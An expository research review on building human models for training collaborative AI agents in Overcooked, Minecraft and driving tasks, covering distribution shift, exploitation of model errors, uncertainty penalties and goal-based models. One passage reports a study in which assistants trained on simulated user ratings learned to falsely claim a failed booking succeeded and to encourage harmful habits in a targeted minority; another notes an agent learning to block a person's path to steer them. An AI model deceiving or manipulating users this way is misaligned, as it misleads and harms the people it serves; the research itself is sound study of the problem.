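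There are other reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The 224 in the main test reflects the number of games, not people, so the analysis treats several games by one person as separate evidence. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Carroll and colleagues noted that only two layouts had error bars that didn't overlap. Another asked about learning effects, since the layouts always came in the same order. The agents in the human study also differed slightly from those in the simulation, because the researchers later improved the training settings and updated the simulated results but did not repeat the study with people.

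A larger study by Strouse and colleagues supports part of the finding. Each of the 114 participants played with every kind of agent, so each person served as their own comparison. The clone-trained agent again outscored the self-play agent (p < .001). It did not deliver significantly more soups than population-trained agents, although participants preferred it (p = .003). The population in this study had 32 members instead of three, so the clone-trained agent's advantage over population training may depend on how small the population is. The best agent in this study trained with partners of varied skill and used no human data.

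### Where the clone was a poor model

Carroll and colleagues attribute the weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to poor clones. Strouse and colleagues recorded their own games and fitted their own clones, which were also poor in those two layouts, so an unlucky data set is less likely to be the cause. Both layouts reward passing things over a counter, and a clone that doesn't do its part leaves its partner waiting.

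Poor training of the agent can also lead to bad results, even when the clone is good. In one position in Asymmetric Advantages, the agent had learned to leave most of the hard work to the clone, and it did the same with people. A developer would not have been able to tell from the score alone whether to collect better human data or fix the reinforcement learning.

The researchers also checked how well each model predicted what people did in the games with agents. The self-play and population-trained agents predicted poorly, and both clones did much better. The true difference was probably larger than reported, because the researchers raised every predicted probability below 0.001 to that value. This mostly helped the self-play and population-trained agents, which often gave high probability to the wrong action.

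This test used states that people reached with an artificial partner, so it is directly relevant to distribution shift. The clones were still of some use in those states. But the researchers pooled the games with all three agents, so we cannot tell from the figures whether people became harder to predict when they worked with the most helpful agent.

### What the players did

In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top pot, while people used both. The agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. The bottom pot was visible, but neither copy had used it in self-play, so the agent had no practice in helping a partner who did. The clone-trained agent learned to use either pot, depending on the situation.

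In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually moved in one fixed direction for each part of the job. If a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent was more flexible. It kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

Carroll and colleagues call these observations speculative, and later measurements confirm only some of them. Strouse and colleagues scored each player's preference between two pots from 0 for equal use to 1 for using a single pot. People scored 0.14, while self-play agents strongly preferred one pot, as expected. Clone-trained agents also strongly preferred one pot, so training with a clone does not reliably prevent this behaviour.

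People also adapted to the agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents always took a finished soup right and then down to the serving counter, even if someone was standing in the top right corner and going down first would have avoided them. Participants learned to keep that corner clear. Carroll and colleagues think such adjustments explain why the differences between agents were smaller with people than in simulation, where the proxy could not learn. The self-play agents had the most awkward habits to work around, so they gained the most, and part of their score was due to their human partners' adjustments.

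People can adapt to a partner in this way without changing the team's score. In an Overcooked experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played repeatedly with an AI partner delivered a growing share of the soups themselves and spent less effort on onions, while the total score stayed about the same. A behavioural clone of these players fitted to the early rounds would have become less accurate, and a developer who watched only the score would not have noticed.

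### Did the human data help, or just the variety?

Carroll and colleagues raise another possible explanation for their results. A clone acts partly at random and makes mistakes, so an agent that trains with one encounters more states than it would in self-play. Perhaps any erratic partner would have helped as much, even one that didn't resemble a person.

They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust, but it did not solve the problem. The coupled planner also did badly with the proxy, even though planners can work out a move from any state and so should not be affected by unfamiliar ones. Neither reason is conclusive. Three agents that train together may offer little variety, and Strouse and colleagues note that shared rewards encourage the members of a population to play alike. The planner did badly partly because of shortcuts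 in its search.

The gold-standard agent, which trained with the proxy itself, provides better evidence. The training clone and the proxy were made by the same method, and both were noisy. If only noise mattered, agents trained with either one should have done equally well in the test. The gold-standard agent did better, so at least part of the benefit comes from training with a partner that resembles the test partner.

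In later experiments, reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) started training games from states taken from human recordings. They then tested the agents in hand-designed situations with an obvious right move, such as picking up a needed plate from a counter. The varied starts raised scores on these tests. But in whole games with a set of simulated people, agents trained with models cloned from human play scored no higher than without the varied starts, and agents trained with hand-built human models scored lower. Knott and colleagues also warn that states from games between two people may be the wrong ones to practise if people and agents reach different states together. All their agents trained with human models, so the experiment does not show whether varied starts would help agents trained by self-play.

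In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested that on the original five layouts. They trained ten self-play agents separately and paired each with all the others. Then they trained a new set of agents that still practised only with copies of themselves, but started their games from states collected when different agents played together.

| Layout | Self-play: with itself | Self-play: with another agent | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with another agent |
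|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, varying the starting states nearly eliminated the points lost when an agent played with a separately trained partner. In Counter Circuit, it cut the loss from 104 points to 44. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures between separately trained agents happen because the agents have experienced too few different states. This makes the rival explanation much stronger than it looked in 2019.

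However, their agents did not play with people. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play agents did almost as well with self-play agents they had not trained with as with their training partners. Yet in the 2019 study, these were among the layouts where self-play agents did worse with people than the clone-trained agent did. The two studies trained their agents differently, so the comparison is rough. But if every self-play agent ignores the same pot, the agents will still play well together, and only a test with people will reveal the problem.

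Training on more states also helps less when partners need to agree on a signal. Gessler and colleagues made harder kitchens in which, for example, only one cook can see the recipe, and most of the performance loss remained there even with varied starts. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, later had language models write policies as code and improve them through self-play. Policies from separate runs of the same model worked well together on all six of these harder layouts. These Overcooked tests did not involve human partners either.

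Carroll and colleagues wanted to train one agent for arbitrary kitchens, because a wider range of states might force self-play agents to learn more general habits. Zhang and colleagues trained agents across many kitchens and tested them with 73 people on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens the agents had not trained on. An agent trained by self-play across kitchens scored lower with people than one that had also trained with a variety of partners. The human study did not include a clone-trained agent, so it cannot show whether human data would have added anything.

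Gessler and colleagues played with the 2019 agents, which are available in an online demonstration. When the researchers left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stopped making progress, although they could still do every step needed for a soup. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting down an onion and picking it up again. The clone-trained agents had the same trouble, so whatever variety the clone added to their training did not prepare them for a few misplaced plates.

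## Why does training against a human model seek out the model's errors?

Training against a human model rewards an assistant's behaviour if it helps, but also if the model wrongly predicts that the person will do their part. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that cooks will collect plates from a far counter, a robot trained with it learns to leave plates there. If the model underestimates how well another arrangement would work, the robot learns to avoid it. The trained robot therefore ends up in states where the model is too optimistic more often than it would by chance.

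### The best-looking plan is usually overrated

Suppose a robot has 100 plans that would all earn the same with a real cook. The human model's estimate for each plan contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 point. A plan picked at random has an expected error of zero. But the robot picks the plan with the highest estimate, and

E( max(e₁, …, e₁₀₀) ) ≈ 2.5,

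so the chosen plan is overrated by about 2.5 points on average. With 10 plans the figure is 1.5, and with a million it is 4.9.

The robot loses nothing here, because the plans are equally good. But overrated plans can lead it to pass over a better plan whose value the model predicts accurately. Suppose a familiar plan would earn 10 points, as the model correctly predicts, and the other 100 would earn 9 each. The highest estimate among those 100 is about 11.5, so the robot almost always picks that plan and earns 9 instead of 10.

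A clone's errors also tend to be larger where it has less data. If an agent must choose among 100 equally good plans, 50 might stay in familiar states, where the clone's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 50 might rearrange the kitchen, where the standard deviation is 1. A random choice would rearrange the kitchen half the time. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate would do so almost every time, because the highest estimate is about 2.2 too high among the kitchen plans and only about 0.2 too high among the familiar ones.

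Real errors are correlated because every estimate comes from the same clone, and a mistake that raises all the estimates equally does not affect the choice of plan. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of 0.75, the 2.5 points shrink to about 1.25.

### Evidence that training exploits the model

Carroll and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning "will exploit" the weaknesses of a cloned human model in unfamiliar states. Yang and colleagues make the same argument, but neither study tested it directly. Yang and colleagues did find that the best response to their weakest clone, which never delivered a soup, worked less well with a simulated person than a self-play agent did. But that clone got stuck in ordinary kitchens, so it would have been a poor training partner even if training had not exploited its errors.

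Exploitation is clearer when real performance falls while the score in the model keeps improving. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, saw this when they trained simulated robots inside learned models of physics. For three of the four robots, performance in the true environment could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of training. The researchers attribute this drop to over-exploitation of the model.

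Something similar happens with user simulators, which are language models that play the human user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes customer-service agents trained with either a nearly deterministic user simulator or a more varied one. The agent trained with the nearly deterministic simulator earned higher rewards in training, but its results on a separate benchmark got worse, while the other agent's results held up. The benchmark users were also simulated, so the experiment does not show how either agent would do with people.

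Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did test with people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained a chat assistant with a language model instructed to act as a user. The assistant's score in conversations with this simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in a study with 283 participants, the trained assistant won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained one, which is no detectable improvement. An assistant trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages won 58.1%.

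The gain in simulation did not carry over, but these results do not show that the first assistant had learned tricks specific to its simulator. Such tricks should have given it an advantage with that simulator, yet the second assistant scored 88.7 there without ever having trained with it. The first assistant may have had too little practice with users who are vague or uncooperative.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give an example of what such training can find. They trained chat assistants to get good ratings from simulated users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another task, only 2% of the users would reward encouragement of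 harmful habits. The assistant learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful habits, while behaving properly with everyone else.

Williams and colleagues then used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

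These experiments had no real users, though Williams and colleagues think it plausible that a minority of people would give such ratings. If they are right, the human model is accurate about those people, and the problem is using ratings as the reward, which a better human model would not fix. Still, if training can find 2% of users, it can presumably also find an error that affects only 2% of a model's predictions.

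An assistant trained with an imperfect simulator can still be useful. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that an assistant trained with simulated users learned useful ways of asking questions, which also worked with people. Real participants answered fewer questions than before, a change that the simulator's model of impatience was not designed to capture.

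### Penalising uncertain predictions

One remedy is to lower the score of plans whose outcome the human model cannot predict reliably. Methods for doing this come from offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Researchers developed many of these methods for models of physics, but the steps are the same for a human model.

The developer first fits several clones to the same recordings, each from different random starting weights. Such a group is called an *ensemble*. In familiar states the clones make similar predictions because the data constrain them all. In unfamiliar states they extrapolate differently, so their disagreement is a warning that the recordings offer little guidance. The developer turns the disagreement into a number u(s, a) and trains the assistant with the reward

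r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where λ sets how many points a unit of uncertainty costs. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, introduced this form of penalty.

Suppose the robot can fetch a plate itself while the cook brings the last onion, or leave a plate beside the cook and start on the next soup. The second plan saves time, but only if the cook uses the plate. Five clones predict how likely the cook is to do their part:

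| | Robot fetches the plate | Robot leaves a plate beside the cook |
|---|---|---|
| Points if the cook does their part | 10 | 15 |
| Range of the five predictions | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.20 to 0.95 |
| Average prediction | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Predicted points | 8.0 | 9.75 |
| Disagreement (highest minus lowest) | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Score with λ = 5 | 7.8 | 6.0 |

Without a penalty, the robot leaves the plate, and with λ above about 2.5 it fetches the plate itself. If real cooks would use the plate 30% of the time, leaving it earns 4.5 points, so the penalty raises the score by 3.5. If they would use it 90% of the time, leaving it earns 13.5 points, and the penalty lowers the score by 5.5.

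Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for this method. Write U(π) for the total uncertainty that assistant π meets in simulation, and suppose that λU(π) is always at least as large as the error in the predicted return. (The return-error bound shows how large λ must be.) If π̂ is the assistant with the highest penalised score, then for every other assistant π

J(π̂, h) ≥ J(π, h) − 2λU(π).

The proof has three steps. First, the real return of π̂ is at least its penalised score, because the penalty is at least as large as any overestimate by the model. Second, that score is at least as high as the penalised score of π. Third, the penalised score of π is at most 2λU(π) below its real return, because the model may underestimate that return by up to λU(π) and the penalty subtracts another λU(π). U(π) is small for an assistant that behaves like the partner in the recordings, so π̂ should do about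 as well as that partner or better.

Kidambi and colleagues use a hard limit instead. When the ensemble's disagreement passes a threshold, the simulation moves to a halt state with a large negative reward and stays there. Their robots then improved steadily, and the predicted return never rose far above the real one. Yu and colleagues point out that a soft penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

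A developer can also limit the state distribution directly, for example by rejecting any assistant that makes some states more than three times as common as they are in the recordings. In the earlier kitchen example, this limit would reduce rearranged states from 60% of moments to 3% and the clone's overall error from 24.8% to 3.1%, but the robot could hardly rearrange anything.

### Where caution fails

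The guarantee depends on a measure of uncertainty that never understates the model's error, and nobody has such a measure for models of people. Clones fitted to the same recordings can agree and all be wrong. Training then favours the states where the penalty is too small, for the same reason that it favours overrated plans. Disagreement between clones also doesn't reveal concept shift, because every clone confidently predicts the cook's old habit and the robot receives no penalty.

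The choice of measure matters too. Yu and colleagues used the largest spread predicted by any model in the ensemble, rather than disagreement between the models. With people, this can penalise ordinary variety. If cooks go left half the time and every clone predicts that, the predicted spread is large even though the clones are right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement as a measure of uncertainty from lack of data, as distinct from randomness in the environment.

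A penalty can also make an agent worse than the behaviour in its data. In one test, Yu and colleagues used recordings that included expert runs of a hopping robot. Their method scored 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without it, while simple cloning scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that the method often fails to reach expert level when the data contain expert behaviour. Researchers still use the method, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a version to real robots.

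### New help from old recordings

The main objection to caution is that an assistant kept close to old behaviour cannot offer new kinds of help. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) partly answer this objection with an agent that learned Overcooked directly from recordings of pairs of people, without a simulator or a separate clone. They trained it with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state and lowers the estimates for actions not in the data.

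The recorded data consisted of 20 games with the usual goal and 5 in which one player had a small extra reward for moving ingredients to counters, which the other player did not know about. Under the new goal, a soup in Asymmetric Advantages earned double if the human delivered it, and a soup in Forced Coordination earned double if it contained only tomatoes. Ten people played with the agents, for a total of 30 games per layout and method. On both the old and the new goals, the offline agent outscored a behaviour-cloned agent, one cloned from only the ten best games, and one trained with a population of self-play partners.

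In one game, the agent put a plate near the person and went to fetch ingredients. The person dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked that no pair in the recordings had played this sequence. But in some recorded games a player had put a plate on a counter, and in others a player had picked up a plate that happened to be close. From the second kind of recording, the agent learns to give a high value to the state "plate beside the partner", since a delivery follows. Training passes that value back to the actions that lead to this state, including putting down a plate. The agent can therefore learn the whole sequence even though each half comes from a different game.

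In a second experiment, the agent also estimated the person's current strategy from the last few moments of play. It learned to block the way to the onions until the person went for the more valuable tomatoes. With a scripted partner that always took onions, all the methods scored about the same, so this agent's higher scores with people probably came from changing people's behaviour. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the same skill could do harm if the agent has the wrong goal.

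The study had only ten participants, and it tested neither an agent trained with a clone nor a version of the method without the conservative term. It therefore shows that cautious training can produce new kinds of help, but not how much the caution contributed. The researchers had also deliberately collected varied recordings, and the plate trick depended on someone having picked up a nearby plate.

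Another reply to the objection is that a penalty on uncertainty still allows new behaviour where the model can predict the result. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the goal to jumping while running. Their agent scored 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run. However, the laws of motion are the same for a running and a jumping cheetah, whereas people may respond to a new kind of help in ways that their old behaviour does not reveal.

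Kidambi and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every offline method. In the worst case, how far a learned policy falls short of the best one grows with the share of time the best policy spends in situations missing from the data. To learn whether cooks would use a plate left beside them, someone has to put plates there and record what the cooks do.

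## Can a human model be built that still predicts people in new situations?

A human model can predict behaviour in unrecorded situations only with an assumption that connects them to the recorded ones. A neural network trained to imitate cooks relies on the assumption that they act alike when the network's inputs are alike. Another kind of model relies on the assumption that cooks want the same things in the new kitchen as in the old one and pursue them fairly sensibly.

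*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares two flexible machine-learning methods with two economic models, using data from 44 groups of people who had put a cash value on lotteries. When fitted and tested on the same group, each machine-learning method beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The researchers then fitted each method on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods reached when fitted to the test group itself. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was 6.42 for a random forest, one of the machine-learning methods, and 2.62 for prospect theory, one of the economic models.

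A small example in the same paper illustrates the difference. A person values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree fitted to that one answer predicts $3 for every lottery. An economic model instead uses the answer to estimate how much the person dislikes risk. A second lottery has a 10% chance of paying $20 and otherwise pays $10, and the person values it at $11. The tree still predicts $3, which is less than the smallest prize, while the economic model predicts just under $11.

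The economic models lost most of their advantage among 30 groups, nearly all of which had valued the same lotteries. They therefore helped with covariate shift, where the lotteries change, but not with concept shift, where people give different answers to the same lottery. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, a 2025 review, calls for more evidence on how widely the result holds.

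### Pursuing a goal imperfectly

The most common goal-based human model is *Boltzmann rationality*. It gives each action b in state s the probability

P(b | s) = exp(β Q(s, b)) / Σ_c exp(β Q(s, c)),

where Q(s, b) is the total reward the person can expect after action b, the sum runs over all available actions c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, the probability of the first is

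1 / (1 + exp(−β (Q₁ − Q₂))).

Suppose plates lie on two counters and each step loses a cook one point. In the recordings, cooks choose the nearer counter 73% of the time when it saves them one step, which gives β ≈ 1. If β were 0, cooks would choose at random, and if it were very large, they would always take the shorter route. Now the robot moves the plates so that those on one counter are three steps closer than those on the other. The model predicts that cooks will choose the closer plates 1 / (1 + e⁻³) ≈ 95% of the time, even though the recordings include no such kitchen.

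The prediction assumes that the designer knows the reward or can estimate it from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning), and that β, the person's degree of rationality, is the same in the new kitchen. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β vary from state to state, partly because simple algorithms often overestimate how rational people are in a collaboration. This makes the model more realistic, but the designer then has to extrapolate β to states without data.

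### How will a driver react to an untried manoeuvre?

A goal-based model can predict how people will react to things the assistant has never done. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), tested how useful this is in a simulated traffic problem. A robot car is driving in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and another driver is coming up from behind. The robot can let the driver pass first, but it does best if it pulls into the left lane in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room.

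The goal-based model represented the driver as wanting to make progress, avoid other cars, keep to the lane, stay on the road and drive smoothly, and had to learn only how much each goal matters. The rival model, a neural network, predicted the driver's movements from recent history and the robot's plan. The researchers first trained both models on recordings of the driver alone on the road.

With the goal-based model, the robot pulled in front from the start, before it had any data on how the driver reacts to robots. With the network, it waited, because the network had learned from solo driving, where the robot's actions have no effect. Adding recordings of the robot driving at a constant speed near the driver did not change this. Adding recordings of the robot's own trips did not help either, because the robot never pulled in front and so never recorded a driver making room. The network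 matched the goal-based model's performance only when the researchers added data from a robot that already had the best plan, and it needed roughly ten times as much data.

The simulated driver in this test behaved exactly as the goal-based model assumed, so the test shows how much a correct assumption helps. Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways. One version had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The goal-based model still did better with little data, and the network caught up in most cases but did not overtake it. The goal-based model also tended to do better when the researchers trained both models with the original driver and tested them with a changed one.

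Some of this success was luck. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a lot, so the robot pulled in front. This earned more reward over the whole trip than the plan based on a correct prediction would have, because the robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead. Swamy and colleagues expect that a network with enough data of the right kind would usually outperform the goal-based model. They had also tried an easier task, in which the robot had to make a driver ahead move out of the way, and found that most wrong predictions still led to the right plan.

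### People who are wrong in the same way every time

Boltzmann rationality treats every departure from the best action as an independent mistake. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, illustrate what this misses with a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the reward is known and fixed, the Boltzmann model still confidently predicts route B on the fifth day.

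Their alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies:

p(h) ∝ exp(β J(h)),

where J(h) is the expected total reward of a person who follows policy h. Good policies are more probable than bad ones, but each person is assumed to stick to one. Every action is therefore evidence about which policy the person has, and Bayes' rule turns the evidence into better predictions.

A simplified version with two routes shows the effect. Suppose the Boltzmann rule gives route A a probability of 12% every morning. Suppose instead that 12% of people have A as their usual route, 88% have B, and everyone takes their usual route nine days out of ten. After one day on route A, the probability that A is the person's usual route rises to 55%. After four days it is above 99%, so the predicted probability of A on the fifth day is 90%.

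Real tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes a random vector as an extra input and produces a different policy for each vector. Training favoured policies that score well and differ from one another. The researchers then simulated thousands of games with these policies and trained a second network to predict a player's next action from the game so far. Neither network needed human data.

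The test data were games between two people that Carroll and colleagues had recorded in three Overcooked layouts. A Boltzmann model and a self-play agent did no better than random guessing. The new model was almost as accurate as a clone trained on other human games, even though it had less than three minutes to learn about each player.

It also made a better training partner than the Boltzmann model. Agents trained with it scored higher when paired with a cloned human proxy, and did almost as well as an agent trained with a clone. Surprisingly, agents that could remember the partner's earlier actions did about as well as agents that could not. Adapting to the partner's habits may not have helped the assistant, or agents with memory may just be hard to train.

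The test games had no assistant, so they show only that a model without human data can predict people in *familiar* situations. But updating the model during a game could also help with one kind of concept shift. If a cook has stopped fetching plates because the robot always does it, the model can learn the new habit after a few soups, but only if the habit belongs to a policy with a reasonably high prior probability, meaning one that scores well under the assumed reward.

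### Starting a clone from a competent player

Designers can also build the assumption that people are competent into a clone. Yang and colleagues did this with an *optimal behaviour prior*, starting some of their clones from the weights of a self-play agent. They point out that starting from random weights amounts to assuming that people act at random. A clone that starts from the self-play agent's weights can already make soup, so it only has to learn from the human data how people differ from a good player.

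The self-play agent had trained in about 1.5 million randomly generated kitchens. Yang and colleagues then recorded a simulated person playing with a copy of itself in 40 kitchens, with one 400-step game in each. They fitted three clones to these games and tested them in five other kitchens, chosen to range from very easy to very hard.

| Clone's starting weights | Cross-entropy in the test kitchens | Score with a copy of itself |
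|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.60 | Zero in all five kitchens |
| Self-play agent | 1.70 | Much closer to the simulated person |
| Self-play agent, only the last layer retrained | 1.61 | Also closer, and better in the harder kitchens |

A developer who chose the clone with the best cross-entropy would get the only one that cannot make soup. That clone scored well largely by predicting "wait", and it gave waiting an even higher probability than the simulated person did.

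A simple calculation shows how little the loss reveals here. Take a model that ignores the kitchen completely and always gives waiting a probability of 55% and each of the other five actions 9%. If waiting makes up 55% of the data, the cross-entropy of this model is

−0.55 log 0.55 − 0.45 log 0.09 ≈ 1.41.

If the reported figures are plain averages with natural logarithms, this useless model would have scored better than all three clones. Slightly worse prediction of the waiting can outweigh much better prediction of the few actions that matter for the soup.

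Yang and colleagues started with the self-play agent's weights when they trained an assistant with the plain clone, but the resulting assistant did worse than the self-play agent. Training with a bad human model had therefore made a capable agent less helpful. Assistants trained with the other two clones scored highest with the simulated person in almost every kitchen, though sometimes by a small margin. They stayed out of the person's way, while the self-play agent often forced the person to take another path.

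This was an easy test for the optimal behaviour prior, because the prior assumes that people are nearly optimal and the simulated person was nearly optimal by design. At each step, the simulated person chose the next task, planned a route and took the first move, except that half the time it waited instead. Two noisier simulated people gave similar results in preliminary experiments. None of the tests involved real people, who also form habits, misjudge distances and misunderstand their partners.

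### Eight human models in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues did use real people, both to compare human models and to test the resulting assistant. Two of their eight models were the efficient builders mentioned earlier. Three were clones, one fitted to sessions in which people built alone, one to sessions in which an expert human helped them, and one to both. The other three each combined a clone with a search that looks ahead for actions that bring the house closer to the blueprint, but favours actions to which the clone assigns a high probability.

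| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with helper | House completed after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder (PPO) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| Efficient builder (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| Clone with search, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Participants | – | – | 42% | 95% |

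The clone predicted single actions best but built far too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated. Combined with the search, it built about as fast as the participants. That match is partly due to tuning, since a setting that gave the clone less influence completed 60% of the house in five minutes and predicted people less well.

The search made predictions slightly worse, by 0.09 when people built alone and by 0.21 when they had a helper. So the assumption that people build efficiently towards the goal seems to fit less well when they have a helper. They may stop to watch the helper, for example, or leave work for the helper to do. But 18 recorded sessions are too few to be sure.

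The same data allow a small direct test of distribution shift. The clone fitted only to solo sessions had a cross-entropy of 2.11 on solo sessions and 2.15 on sessions with a helper, where the clone fitted only to sessions with a helper had 2.06. Training on the wrong kind of session therefore made predictions only slightly worse, and the clone fitted to all the sessions did better than both. However, the helper was an experienced human player, and an AI assistant could well change people's behaviour more.

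Removing the clone's memory of the session so far had a larger effect, raising its cross-entropy on solo sessions from 1.89 to 2.13. This fits Laidlaw and Dragan's argument that earlier actions reveal a person's habits, though memory can also help a clone in other ways, such as by showing how skilled the person is.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how the human model affects the assistant by training one assistant with each of the eight models and pairing every assistant with every model. The assistants trained with the efficient builders did worst, and those trained with the search-based clones did best overall. All the partners in this comparison were simulated, and three of the eight were search-based clones, which may have favoured the assistants trained with that type.

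Of the human models in the table, only the search-based clone was used to train an assistant for the study with people. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions, in random order. They rated this assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with it than when building alone. Several were impressed that when they removed one wrong block, the assistant removed others like it.

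The study shows that an assistant trained with a partly goal-based human model can help real people build houses it has never seen. It does not show how much the choice of human model contributed, because no participant worked with an assistant trained with any of the other seven human models. The imitating assistant was trained by a different method, so comparing against it does not isolate the effect of the human model.

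### Routines, inner speech and learning partners

People sometimes act without thinking about a goal. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that they often follow simple routines, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. Its method uses a language model to write many short programs that could explain what a person has done so far, then gives more weight to the programs whose predictions come true. These programs can run in a new place without retraining.

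Ten people acted out ten routines in a grid world with coloured blocks. The method predicted their next moves better than a behaviour-cloning model or a method that infers goals, and about as well as 25 human observers did. The observers were much better at some tasks, including the goal-directed task of moving all pink blocks to a corner. To test transfer, Jha and colleagues watched an agent for 20 steps, moved it to a different environment and predicted its next ten actions. Accuracy fell, but the method was still more accurate than the alternatives. The agents in the transfer test followed scripts, and even the human participants had been asked to carry out a routine, so the assumption was largely true in both experiments.

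*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) adds inner speech to a clone as a hidden cause of its actions. The clone first generates inner speech suited to the state, then chooses an action based on both. The inner speech lets the same clone behave in several ways in one state, much as the random vector does in the Boltzmann policy distribution.

*MindZero* (2026) trains a small language model to infer what a person has in mind as they act, without labelled examples. Twelve participants did four simulated household tasks. They were 19.7% faster with an assistant that used the trained model than alone, and 2.6% faster with one that used the same model before training. With the larger Gemini 3 Flash they were 23.4% faster, but the standard errors were above six percentage points, so this result is not distinguishable from the trained model's. Because the study tested real people on tasks from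 a held-out test set, it is some of the better evidence that inferring a person's aims can carry over to new tasks.

Theoretical work now also models people who learn. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly, where only the person knows the true situation. Their algorithms bring the pair to about 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best possible joint score, minus a shortfall whose average per round shrinks towards zero. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, under the usual assumptions about what computers can do quickly. The guarantee applies when the person follows the paper's algorithm for the human side, and whether real people learn in a similar way is an empirical question.

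### When the built-in assumption is false

A goal-based model applies its assumption about people's goals in every new state, whether or not the assumption is true there. The robot from the earlier example can leave a plate beside the cook, which earns 15 points if the cook uses it, or fetch the plate itself for an expected 8 points. The model might predict that 95% of cooks will use the plate because it saves them three steps, which gives leaving it an expected 14.25 points. If only 30% of real cooks use it, because the others don't notice it or think it belongs to the robot, leaving it earns 4.5 points on average, less than fetching it would.

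A plain clone might be just as wrong. But an ensemble of clones would probably disagree about such an unfamiliar state, and a penalty on disagreement could then keep the robot from relying on the prediction. Five Boltzmann models fitted to the same recordings, however, would all predict about 95% because they share the assumption that produces that number, so the robot would get no warning. The assumption that lets a model extrapolate therefore also makes its mistakes harder to detect.

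A compromise is to use each kind of model where it works best. Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, studied this for predicting other drivers. A learned predictor captures the details of ordinary driving, while a goal-based one misses human biases but is much more robust to distribution shift. The combined system uses the learned predictor in common cases and the goal-based one elsewhere. Deciding when to switch is difficult. Sun and colleagues found that ensembles might not be reliable enough, but some very simple methods did surprisingly well, including a classifier trained to spot typical faults in the predicted paths. Such methods can detect that the learned predictor is failing, but they do not check whether the goal-based prediction is any better.

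Developers can test an assumption before they rely on it by holding out whole situations instead of random moments. Andrews and colleagues held out groups of people, and Yang and colleagues held out kitchens. For Overcooked, a developer could fit a model to four layouts, predict what people do in the fifth, and repeat this until each layout has been held out once. That would show whether the assumption holds in a new kitchen. The held-out data would have to include people receiving a new kind of help to show whether the assumption holds for that too.

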